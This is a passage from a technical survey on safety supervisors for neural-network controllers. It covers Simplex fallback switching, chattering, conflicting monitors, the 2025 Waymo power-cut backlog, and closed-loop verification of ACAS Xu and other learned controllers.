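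The obligation protects safety but does not prevent constant switching, because a designer can satisfy it by choosing "not *M*" as *N*. Slagel and colleagues do this for the fixed-wing aircraft that has to stay near a circle. The fallback returns control to the network at the first check that finds the aircraft back inside the circle, and the network may immediately turn outwards again. The aircraft never leaves its airspace, but it could cross the same boundary repeatedly for the whole flight.

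A companion rule establishes that some run of the system leads back to a state where *M* holds. If a requirement states that the fallback always hands back control, the auditor needs the stronger result that every run leads back to such a state.

### Stricter return conditions and forward simulation

In the original Simplex designs, a learned controller that had issued an unrecoverable command stayed off until a person re-enabled it. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) described how to return control to it automatically. They require that wherever the return condition holds, no command from the learned controller can trigger the fallback in the same step. To avoid frequent switching, they make the return condition stricter than the absence of an alarm.

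One test for switching back simulates the network and the plant for a number of steps and returns control to the network only if the fallback would not have to take over in that time. This is hard for a network that reads camera images, because the supervisor would also have to simulate the images. A wrong prediction causes extra switches but no danger, as long as the ordinary guard still checks every command.

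Their other test requires a minimum distance from the switching boundary. They used it for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over when the nearest obstacle is 0.41 metres away, and the network regains control only when it is 0.81 metres away. The rover needs at least half a second, or five control steps, to cover the 0.4 metres between these distances. But in a corridor narrower than about 1.8 metres, the rover never has 0.81 metres on both sides, so the network can't regain control there.

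The general formula printed for the distance test mistakenly uses the largest distance to any state that would trigger the fallback, instead of the smallest. With this formula, a rover just short of one obstacle could pass the test because another obstacle was far away. The error doesn't affect the rover experiment, because the condition used there takes the smallest sensor reading.

While the fallback drives, the system retrains the network and penalises commands that would have triggered a switch. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs. The network by itself triggered the switching condition in 100 of 1,000 test runs before retraining and in 8 of 1,000 after. The obstacles stood in the same places during training and testing, which made the improvement easier to achieve. After retraining, auditors can no longer use earlier logs to predict how often the fallback will intervene.

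*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that use simulation to decide both when to switch to the fallback and when to switch back. Model predictive shielding simulates the network driving for one update interval and the fallback driving after that, and lets the network act if the combined path is safe. The result can change at every update, so the two controllers may alternate rapidly. The second method, gatekeeper, searches for the longest time the network could drive before the fallback has to take over. A designer could use this time as a condition for switching back, for example by returning control only if the network can drive for at least two seconds.

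### A minimum stay in the fallback

A supervisor can also keep the fallback in control for a fixed time. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) did this for a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states, on 100 random paths each, and counted the robot as recovered once it had stayed within 0.1 metres of the path for 1.5 seconds. The slowest recovery from a state they accepted as recoverable took 12.45 seconds, so they made that the minimum time the fallback stays in control.

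They then simulated each controller 30 times on each of two tracks, one with sharp corners and one with gentle curves. They fully trained one network and stopped training the other early so that it would drive badly.

| Controller | Largest deviation, corners | Average speed, corners | Largest deviation, curves | Average speed, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly trained network alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s | 2.88 m | 0.78 m/s |
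| Badly trained network, supervised | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.59 m | 0.59 m/s |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s | 0.23 m | 0.54 m/s |
| Fully trained network, supervised | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s | 0.19 m | 0.54 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.50 m/s |

The supervisor kept both networks within the limit, but the largest deviation was 0.94 metres, well above the 0.68 metres predicted from the simulated recoveries. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp corners that the simulations did not cover. The minimum stay is the longest recovery time seen in those same simulations, which is not a proven maximum. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes a way to design fallbacks that guarantee recovery by a deadline, which would be a better basis for such a timer.

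On the track with corners, the supervised network was no faster than the fallback alone and strayed further from the path. The 12.45-second stay in fallback contributed to this. At the fallback's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot travels about 6 metres in that time, and the straight sections were only 7.5 or 10 metres long, so one intervention at a corner could keep the robot in fallback for most of the next straight. On the curved track, the supervisor barely intervened, and the robot was 9% faster than with the fallback alone.

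In their 2026 study of the delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues replace the timer with a test of the state. The fallback has an energy-like function *V* and a level *c* below which they have proved that it pulls the robot towards the path. Control returns when

*V*(*x*) ≤ α*c*,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps the return point away from the edge of this region. The robot leaves the fallback as soon as it has recovered, and stays longer if recovery is slow.

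When control returns to the network, the printed algorithm sends the network's first command directly to the robot without the usual prediction. It checks the next command, but that comes 50 milliseconds later, and in that time this robot can travel 7.5 centimetres and turn by 19 degrees. To satisfy an auditor, the designers would have to show that no single command can take the robot from the return region to an unrecoverable state, which is the condition Phan and colleagues stated for Neural Simplex. Alternatively, the supervisor could check the first command like any other.

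### Two stable modes that are unstable together

A minimum stay has another purpose, which a small calculation illustrates. Suppose a machine has two modes, and its state consists of two numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, that should both return to zero. The equation of motion is *x*′ = *A*<sub>1</sub>*x* in mode 1 and *x*′ = *A*<sub>2</sub>*x* in mode 2, with

*A*<sub>1</sub> = [−0.1, 1; −10, −0.1] and *A*<sub>2</sub> = [−0.1, 10; −1, −0.1],

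where a semicolon separates the rows. In either mode alone, the state circles around zero on an ellipse that shrinks by about 10% per second. The ellipse is tall and narrow in mode 1, and low and wide in mode 2.

Now let the supervisor use mode 1 whenever *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> is negative and mode 2 whenever it is positive. Starting from *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1, the state develops as follows:

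| Time | Mode just used | *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | 0 | 1 |
| 0.50 s | 2 | 3.01 | 0 |
| 0.99 s | 1 | 0 | −9.05 |
| 1.49 s | 2 | −27.2 | 0 |
| 1.99 s | 1 | 0 | 82.0 |

Each half-turn multiplies the state by about nine, so after five seconds it is roughly 60,000 times as large. In mode 2 alone, the state would grow to 3.01 in the first quarter-turn, but the next quarter-turn would shrink it to 0.91. The supervisor always switches just before the shrinking quarter-turn. If the designer swapped the two regions, the same modes would shrink the state elevenfold every half-turn. An auditor therefore can't tell from the modes alone whether the combined system is stable.

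A long enough minimum stay rules out this growth. In mode 1, the energy *V*<sub>1</sub> = 10*x*<sub>1</sub>² + *x*<sub>2</sub>² falls as *e*<sup>−0.2*t*</sup>, and in mode 2, *V*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub>² + 10*x*<sub>2</sub>² does the same. Neither energy is ever more than ten times the other, so the energy that counts after a switch is at most ten times the one that counted before it. If the machine stays in each mode for at least *T* seconds, the decay outweighs this jump when

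10*e*<sup>−0.2*T*</sup> < 1, or *T* > ln(10)/0.2 ≈ 11.5 seconds.

This limit is almost exact. If the supervisor switches every 11.4 seconds at the worst moments, the state still grows by just under 1% per stay.

The other remedy is a common Lyapunov function, a single function *V* that falls in every mode. The state then can't grow in the long run, whatever the order and timing of the switches. An auditor can check a proposed function by calculating its rate of change in each mode. No such function exists for the two modes above, since the table shows the state growing.

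Both remedies require assumptions about every mode, and the designer of a supervisor can't make any about how the network drives. Jäger and colleagues describe their *V* as a common Lyapunov function that makes minimum stays unnecessary. Their calculation shows that *V* falls under the fallback for every path curvature considered, but not that it falls under the network. The check on each predicted state protects the robot from the network, and neither that check nor the NASA rule needs a stability theorem. The example with two matrices is relevant when someone argues only that each mode is stable, without such a proof, or when the system switches among several fallbacks.

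Requiring a minimum stay in the network's mode would be dangerous, because the supervisor could not react during it. *Practical Stabilization of Switched Affine Systems under Dwell Time* (2026) proves that even a forced stay in a known mode can let the state temporarily leave its target region. If the following drone's supervisor had to let the network fly for at least one second after each return, the braking guard would need up to 15 metres more distance.

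### Chattering and Zeno behaviour

Chattering is rapid switching between modes, often at a rate limited only by how often the supervisor checks. It typically occurs when the same threshold both triggers the fallback and returns control to the learned controller. In a log, the mode changes at short, roughly equal intervals while the measured value hovers around the threshold.

Chattering wears out actuators and can also undermine the proof. If the brakes need 0.4 seconds to build up to full force but each period in the fallback lasts only 0.1 seconds, the vehicle never brakes as hard as the proof assumes. Like blending, fast switching can make opposite steering commands cancel out.

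Zeno behaviour is an infinite number of switches in a finite time. For example, if a modelled ball keeps half its speed at each bounce and its first flight lasts 1 second, the following flights last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 seconds and so on. The ball bounces infinitely often within 2 seconds, and no run of the model gets past that moment. A safety proof about such a model can succeed simply because no run reaches the time when the violation would occur.

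A real computer can't switch infinitely many times in a finite period, so Zeno behaviour appears mainly in simulation logs. The intervals between switches shrink by a steady factor until the simulation stalls or reaches its smallest time step. On a real computer, the intervals would shrink to the time between checks, and the rest of the log would look like chattering.

The auditor should make sure the log records every check. If a supervisor switches every 50 milliseconds and the log stores the mode every 100 milliseconds, the log shows one mode throughout.

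The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting the return threshold some distance from the threshold that triggers the fallback. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, such a band guarantees a minimum time between switches. In the simplest case, this time is

width of the band / fastest possible change of the measured value.

For the rover, it is 0.4 metres divided by 0.8 m/s, or half a second. This assumes that the reading changes smoothly. If a faulty sensor's reading suddenly jumps by 0.4 metres, the band gives no protection. Jäger and colleagues use a different safeguard for switches among several fallbacks. During a recovery, their supervisor may move only to a fallback with a shorter guaranteed recovery time, so it can switch only a limited number of times.

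### Two limits that the fallback can't both keep

A supervisor often has several monitors, each with its own limit and fallback. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead. One monitor tracks the distance to the obstacle, and its fallback brakes at up to 5 m/s². The vehicle can stop within 40 metres, so this monitor reports a recoverable state.

Another vehicle is 15 metres behind, travelling at 25 m/s. A second monitor tracks that vehicle, and the monitor's fallback is to accelerate at 3 m/s². The gap behind would shrink by only 4.2 metres before the speeds matched, so this monitor also reports a recoverable state.

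But the vehicle can't brake and accelerate at once. If the driver behind starts braking immediately at 3 m/s², the rear vehicle needs 104 metres to stop and would come to rest 89 metres beyond the front vehicle's present position, well past the obstacle. In a single lane, a collision is then unavoidable, although both monitors report that recovery is possible.

Let *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> be the sets from which the vehicle can keep each limit separately. The joint recoverable set, from which one sequence of commands keeps both, satisfies

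*R*<sub>joint</sub> ⊆ *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>,

and it can be much smaller than the intersection. In the example, even if the front vehicle uses the full 60 metres to stop, the gap behind has to be at least 44 metres. The supervisor would have to slow the vehicle long before either monitor alone asked for it.

Many designs resolve conflicts between monitors by priority, for example by letting the obstacle monitor override the rear monitor. When the vehicle cannot meet both limits, the priority only determines which one it breaks. This may still be the right choice, because a mild impact from behind is better than hitting a pedestrian. The auditor should then treat only the highest-priority limit as proved, and ask for evidence that the fallback for that limit does not break the others. The auditor should also check that the override lasts long enough to prevent chattering, in which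 the two monitors make the vehicle brake in one cycle and accelerate in the next.

### Contracts between components

Computing the joint set directly soon becomes impractical because *n* components, each with a learned and a fallback controller, have 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of active controllers, and each combination has its own recoverable set. Ten components have 1,024 combinations. Phan, Yang and colleagues avoid this in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) by giving every component a contract that lists what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. Under their proof rule, if component 1 guarantees *q* whenever *p* holds, and component 2 guarantees *p* unconditionally, then the two together guarantee *q*.

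The example is a simulated rover that must never run out of power. A mission planner chooses targets, and a navigation component drives the rover to them. When the battery is low, the planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last power station it passed. This fallback relies on the return trip using at most (1 + ε) times the energy used since that station. A backtracking controller guarantees this by retracing the recorded path, but the ordinary navigation controller does not, because it may take a detour.

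If the two components had independent supervisors, the planner could switch to its fallback at the right moment while navigation kept its ordinary controller and drained the battery. Phan and colleagues connect the switches with a direct signal, so navigation starts backtracking whenever the planner starts its return.

The contract also supplies the guard. The planner turns back when the battery level *B* satisfies

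*B* ≤ *E*<sub>out</sub> + *E*<sub>back</sub> + *E*<sub>turn</sub> + (1 + ε)*F*,

where *E*<sub>out</sub> is the most energy the rover can use before the planner's next decision, *E*<sub>back</sub> the energy to undo that movement, *E*<sub>turn</sub> the energy to turn round and *F* the energy used since the last station. In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units left out of 100 and arrived with 0.07.

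Phan and colleagues regard the small remainder as a sign of a tight guard. They had set ε to zero because the simulated rover made no errors. The return trip used about 27.5 units, so using 0.3% more would have left the rover stranded. For a real rover, the auditor would ask how the designers measured ε, for example whether they tested on carpet, on slopes and with an old battery.

The contracts also assume that obstacles never move. The collision monitor protects only the ordinary navigation controller, since the backtracking controller follows a path that was free on the way out. If someone puts a box on that path after the rover has passed, no monitor stops the rover from hitting it. The auditor should match every assumption in a contract with a guarantee from another component or with evidence about the environment. If two components each rely on the other's guarantee, the rule above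 does not apply, and the designers need one that handles circular assumptions.

### Fallbacks that end the mission

Braking to a halt often protects the vehicle but abandons the task. A mission can also gradually become impossible even when every command is safe for the vehicle. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied this second problem in a highway simulator. They inserted faults into the high-level commands so that the vehicle skipped a checkpoint, entered a restricted zone or used up its travel budget.

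A Simplex supervisor that checked only for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults, and 44% of missions succeeded, the same as without the supervisor. Tsai and Hariri then added a monitor that predicts whether the vehicle can still complete the mission, and the success rate rose to 73% across 108 runs. When a neural network trained for highway driving supplied the commands, the success rate rose from 28% to 75% across 36 runs.

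When the monitor looked four steps ahead instead of one, the success rate rose from 52% to 72% of runs, and use of the fallback fell from about 17 times per run to about five. Looking further ahead brought almost no additional success. The rate at which the monitor rejected good commands varied between 1% and 11% without a clear pattern. The success rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth, so it may have included only six runs per setting.

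The fallback had intervened in all 30 of the remaining failures, but it only followed the lane and slowed down, which does not bring a vehicle back to a missed checkpoint. In 24 of these runs, the vehicle also broke a safety limit. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback, rather than detection, is the main weakness, although detection was late or absent in nine of the 30. An auditor who sees a high detection rate should therefore also check what the fallback achieved after each alarm.

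### The San Francisco power cut

Some fallbacks stop the vehicle and request help from a person. This works for one vehicle if someone answers quickly, but a whole fleet may need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was young. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

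Waymo (2026) gave the California regulator a more detailed account. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual number, and at about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. Not all of these stops involved dark traffic lights. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to move the car in the remaining cases.

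The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars. SFCTA says at least three cars hindered emergency services and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, one of which was on hold for 53 minutes.

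Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software fault in the cars. Waymo's figures fit that view, since most cars could cross dark junctions and most stopped cars later drove on. But the rule to wait for an answer was part of each car's mode logic, and it relied on an assumption about the control room that failed when hundreds of cars needed an answer.

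This can happen suddenly. In a made-up example, 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars wait only briefly. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. A test with a few cars would never reveal this, because the queue depends on the total number of requests. Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars each assistant covers, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation with real figures.

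The same event can also cut the link to the assistants. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disabled mobile networks as well as traffic lights, although Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam may have required moving them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

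An auditor can treat the control room as one more component with a contract. The car's design assumes an answer within a certain time, and the company has to guarantee it for the largest number of cars that one event could stop. The mode table also needs a row for when no answer comes, because waiting at the entrance to a junction is acceptable for a few seconds but not for ten minutes. That row could, for example, have the car pull over to the kerb after 30 seconds.

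Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. This mark is a new input to the guard, so the auditor would trace who sets it and when it expires. Some traffic lights in a marked region may still be working, and a car that misclassifies a red light as dark might no longer send a request before it crosses.

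## Analysing the network together with the mode logic

So far, an auditor could assume that the learned controller might output any command, because a trusted fallback would take over in time. That argument fails if there is no such fallback, or if every mode puts a network in control. It also isn't enough to prove claims about performance, such as that a robot reaches its charging point within ten seconds, because the proof depends on the commands this particular network would give. In these cases the auditor has to analyse the closed loop, in which the network's commands change the plant's state and the new state becomes the network's next input.

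### How ACAS Xu selects a network

A much-studied example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. The original design looks up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues describe how developers compressed this table into 45 neural networks that take up 5 megabytes.

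The system selects a network using two discrete variables. One is the previous advisory, which is either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The other is the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, rounded to one of nine values. The selected network receives the distance between the aircraft, two angles and their speeds, and gives each of the five advisories a score. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score and uses it to help select the next network.

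In effect, this is a supervisor with 45 modes and a network in each. An auditor can read the rule that selects the mode, but the networks' outputs influence which mode comes next, and the system has no simpler controller to fall back on.

The rule that selects the network also needs checking. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists 50 seconds as the sixth of the nine time values, while Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list 40. In the encounters that Bak and Tran print, the system switches networks at 55 and 35 seconds, which fits a value of 50 and a rule that picks the nearest value. With 40, it would switch at 50 and 30 seconds. If developers trained the networks for one value and the software assumes the other, the software will use the wrong network for ten seconds of a long encounter.

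Much of the research on ACAS Xu verifies one network at a time. A typical property is that the network advises a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This property concerns a single instant, so proving it doesn't establish that the turn comes early enough or that the network selected a second later will continue it. In one encounter that Bak and Tran describe, the system uses ten different networks within 75 seconds.

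### Following a set of states around the loop

To cover a whole encounter, a program can apply reachability analysis to the networks and the plant together:

1. It starts with a set of states and a mode, for example all positions within a certain distance of a point, with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory.
2. It encloses all the outputs that the selected network could produce for this set.
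3. If different parts of the set could lead to different advisories, it splits the set and gives each part its own advisory.
4. It pushes each part through the plant's equations of motion until the next decision, and checks whether any part touches the unsafe states.
5. It splits the parts again wherever they cross a guard, selects the network for each part, and repeats.

The program can stop at the end of the encounter. It can also stop if every new set lies inside the sets it already has, because the system then can't reach anything new.

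The second step is difficult because a network contains many nonlinear units. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's value is positive for some states in the set and negative for others, the program can either split the set and follow both cases exactly or enclose both in one larger set. Splitting may double the work at each such unit, and enclosing adds states that the aircraft can't reach.

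Small additions to the computed set can build up quickly. Suppose a controller observes an offset *x* and gives the command *u* = −*x*, and the next offset is *x* + *u*/2, so the offset halves at every step. A program that stores separate ranges for *x* and *u* does not record that they always have opposite signs. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, the program adds the range from −0.5 to 0.5 and computes a next range from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the true offset is within 0.001 of zero, while the computed range extends to about 58 in both directions. Better programs store sets in a form that keeps the connection between state and command, but they lose some of it whenever they simplify a set.

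The number of mode sequences can also grow too large to analyse. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues consider a system with two possible advisories at every step. After ten steps, a program that records which advisory belongs to which set has 512 sets, while one that combines every set with every advisory has 781,250. Even with this record, an encounter with 60 decisions could have 2<sup>59</sup> sequences (about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>). The method is practical only if most sets lead to a single advisory at most steps.

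### Ten safe encounters and four collisions

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied the method to ten encounters between an aircraft and an intruder at the same altitude, which involve only five of the 45 networks. They did not intend these cases to cover every possible encounter. Speeds and headings were fixed, and the aircraft's starting position could vary by 5,000 feet either way in one direction and 200 feet in the other. Two programs, nnenum and NNV, proved that the aircraft never came within 500 feet of the intruder. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took about 39 hours. Because nnenum relies on a linear approximation that it derives from simulations, an auditor needs to know whether the reachable sets it computes include the approximation error.

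Bak and Tran tried to cover all of them by working backwards. They began with every state that counts as a near mid-air collision and computed which states one second earlier could have led there under the advisory the networks would have given. If a chain of these steps extends back beyond 60,760 feet, where the system is still inactive, it describes a complete encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision. To avoid bounding the networks' outputs over ranges of inputs, they rounded the state to a grid before passing it to a network, so they only had to run the networks at the grid points.

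They divided the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces and usually found a collision in less than a minute. The collisions also happened when they replayed the encounters using the original networks without rounding. The assumptions favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight on.

| Encounter | Aircraft's speed | Intruder's speed | What the system did | Final distance |
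|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder comes into range | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | Advised a turn at once, but the aircraft was too slow | 309 ft |
| Intruder comes from behind | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | Turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path | 254 ft |
| Aircraft start at different altitudes | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | Kept advising right turns to the end | 499 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | Changed from a weak left to a strong right turn about 17 seconds before the collision | Under 500 ft |

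In the second encounter, the system caused the collision. Based on the printed starting positions and courses, the two aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. The third encounter passes through both periods in which the disputed time value matters, so it may not occur if the correct value is 40. The fourth encounter suggests a fault outside the networks. When the angle to the intruder passes 180 degrees, its value jumps between 180 and −180, although the aircraft have hardly moved. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the sudden change of advice.

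Bak and Tran also proved that the system with rounding is safe for part of the speed range, when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It applies to a real aircraft only if the aircraft's software rounds the state in the same way. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 ft/s cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that the method could be extended to continuous time.

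Random simulation would have been a poor substitute for the backward search. Batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained an average of 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they started at different altitudes, or about one collision per 21 million encounters. In 150 million runs at the same altitude, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 ft/s, whereas the backward search found a collision with an aircraft flying at 882 ft/s.

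### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for verification programs, and one of its categories covers plants with neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* how four programs performed on twelve problems. The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the controllers had at most twelve inputs. The table shows some of the results, and a dash means the report lists none.

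| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance for 5 s | Proved in 3.2 s | Proved in 2.9 s | Proved in 0.1 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Wheeled vehicle reaches its goal within 10 s | Proved in 8.0 s | Proved in 10.5 s | – | Proved in 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor reaches a set height and stays there | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | – | Undecided |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | – | Not proved |
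| Robot avoids an obstacle, training for robustness | Proved in 2.3 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | Undecided | – | – | Undecided |

The second row is a performance claim. The two obstacle rows indicate that designers can make a network much easier to verify by training it differently. The set of proved and disproved problems is almost the same as in 2025, but JuliaReach is now several times faster on some of them.

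These proofs cover narrow conditions. In the car-following problem, the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, and the proof covers only the next five seconds, at the end of which the front vehicle is still travelling at about 23 m/s and still braking. The results also depend on how often the controller updates its command. In an inverted pendulum problem, three programs proved that a network meets its specification if it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumes continuous updates, and under that assumption the same network fails the specification.

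Only one of the twelve problems involves switching between networks. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed ACAS Xu as a standard problem, but the 2026 competition used a smaller related system, VerticalCAS. It advises a pilot to climb or descend, and has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach has built-in support for several controllers, so their developers wrote special programs for this problem.

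At the start, the aircraft is about 130 feet above the intruder and descending, and it has to stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. The pilot can choose among up to three accelerations every second, which allows up to 59,049 sequences. The programs checked only two ways of choosing, one where the pilot always picks the middle acceleration and one where the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

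| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

CROWN-Reach produced each answer in less than 0.4 seconds because the starting altitudes span only 4 feet and it could confirm that the whole set led to a single advisory at every step. A wider range of altitudes would force it to split the set and follow several sequences of advisories.

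No network could have prevented the violations in the last row, because the starting state lies outside the recoverable set. The strongest acceleration in the problem is a third of gravity. Even if the pilot immediately pulls up that hard, an aircraft descending at 28.5 ft/s is less than 98 feet above the intruder after two seconds. Before attributing a counterexample to a network, an auditor should check whether any command could have prevented it.

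### Repairing a controller that fails

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that when a proof fails, the real mistake may have happened many steps before the command that led to the unsafe state. For example, a car may already have been going too fast to brake in time. The obvious remedy, forbidding that command, would then come too late. Retraining might correct the original mistake, but it changes the controller everywhere and can introduce new mistakes.

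Their method, ReachECO, follows sets of states forward until one of them becomes unsafe. It then looks for a different command that keeps that set safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a command that keeps the system safe for one step longer, and so on. Once it has a solution for every failure, it checks that the changes are compatible, patches the controller and resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the patch affects. If it gets back to the starting states without finding a solution, it reports the result as unknown.

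Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers for car following, spacecraft docking and driving in two dimensions. Their method requires a controller that divides the state space into a finite number of cells and gives one command in each, which an ordinary network does not do. They used networks that translate exactly into logic circuits, so a patch changes only the chosen cells. This restriction helps an auditor, because the patches form a list of cells and new commands that a person can review one by one.

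### Letting the network act only in certified regions

In a Simplex architecture, the guard depends on where the fallback can recover. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, instead determine where a learned controller is reliable, and let it act only there. Their simulated racing drone has four modes. In one, a planner holds the drone in the target region once it arrives. In two others, the learned controller acts, either inside a region that the researchers certified in advance or inside a smaller region that the drone certifies during flight. Everywhere else, the planner steers the drone towards the nearest certified region.

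Certification here means testing on random samples. To establish with confidence 1 − β that the controller fails in at most a fraction ε of cases, they need

*N* ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + *d*)

samples without a failure, where *d* is the number of quantities that the calculation adjusts. With one adjustable radius, a 1% failure limit and 99.9% confidence, this means 1,582 samples. The drone can run such a test in flight. If a sample fails, it shrinks the region to exclude the failure and tests again with new samples.

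This guarantee is much weaker than a proof about every state. Up to 1% of the certified region may still be dangerous, and a flight doesn't visit states at random. A learned controller may keep steering towards the dangerous part, as the planner did in the earlier cart experiment. Repeated attempts at certification also give a bad region more chances to pass by luck, so ten attempts may lower the confidence from 99.9% to 99%. Smith and colleagues leave certifying the complete procedure to future work.

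The recovery mode is worth checking separately. The planner starts its search from the learned controller's outputs, so it isn't an independent fallback, and the certificates apply only to the regions where the learned controller acts.

### A Boeing network at minimum distance

Sometimes checking a single instant is enough to reveal a fault. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes an analysis of a Boeing network that had learned, by trial and error in simulation, to steer an aircraft so that it stays at least 2,000 metres from others. The analysts used Marabou, a program that either proves that a network has a property for a whole range of inputs or finds an input that violates it.

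Marabou can't follow a whole flight, so the analysts looked at the moment when the distance *d* is exactly 2,000 metres. Let *v*<sub>o</sub> and *v*<sub>i</sub> be the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder, β the angle to the intruder, ψ the difference between their headings, and δ the angle by which the network turns the aircraft in the next second. The distance then changes at the rate

*d*′ = *v*<sub>i</sub> cos(β − ψ) − *v*<sub>o</sub> cos(β − δ).

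If this is negative, the aircraft breaks the limit. It can turn by at most 3 degrees per second, so at equal speeds the network's choice matters only if the headings differ by less than 3 degrees. The analysts searched only these cases, in which a suitable turn would have prevented the violation. They still found violations for every intruder angle they sampled between 0 and 180 degrees.

The analysts also checked six typical situations, and the network behaved as expected in only one. According to Cofer, it always turned away from an aircraft flying dangerously close in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. They suspect that such situations rarely came up in training, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

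The result doesn't show that a flight would ever reach these states. Finding out would require tracing them back to ordinary starting positions, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu. In the flight demonstration, a supervisor compared the Boeing network's plan with a backup planner's and could switch between them. If the backup planner and the switching logic are sound, they limit the harm this fault can cause, whereas the ACAS Xu prototype has no way to limit such harm.

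### Networks that learn to rely on the supervisor

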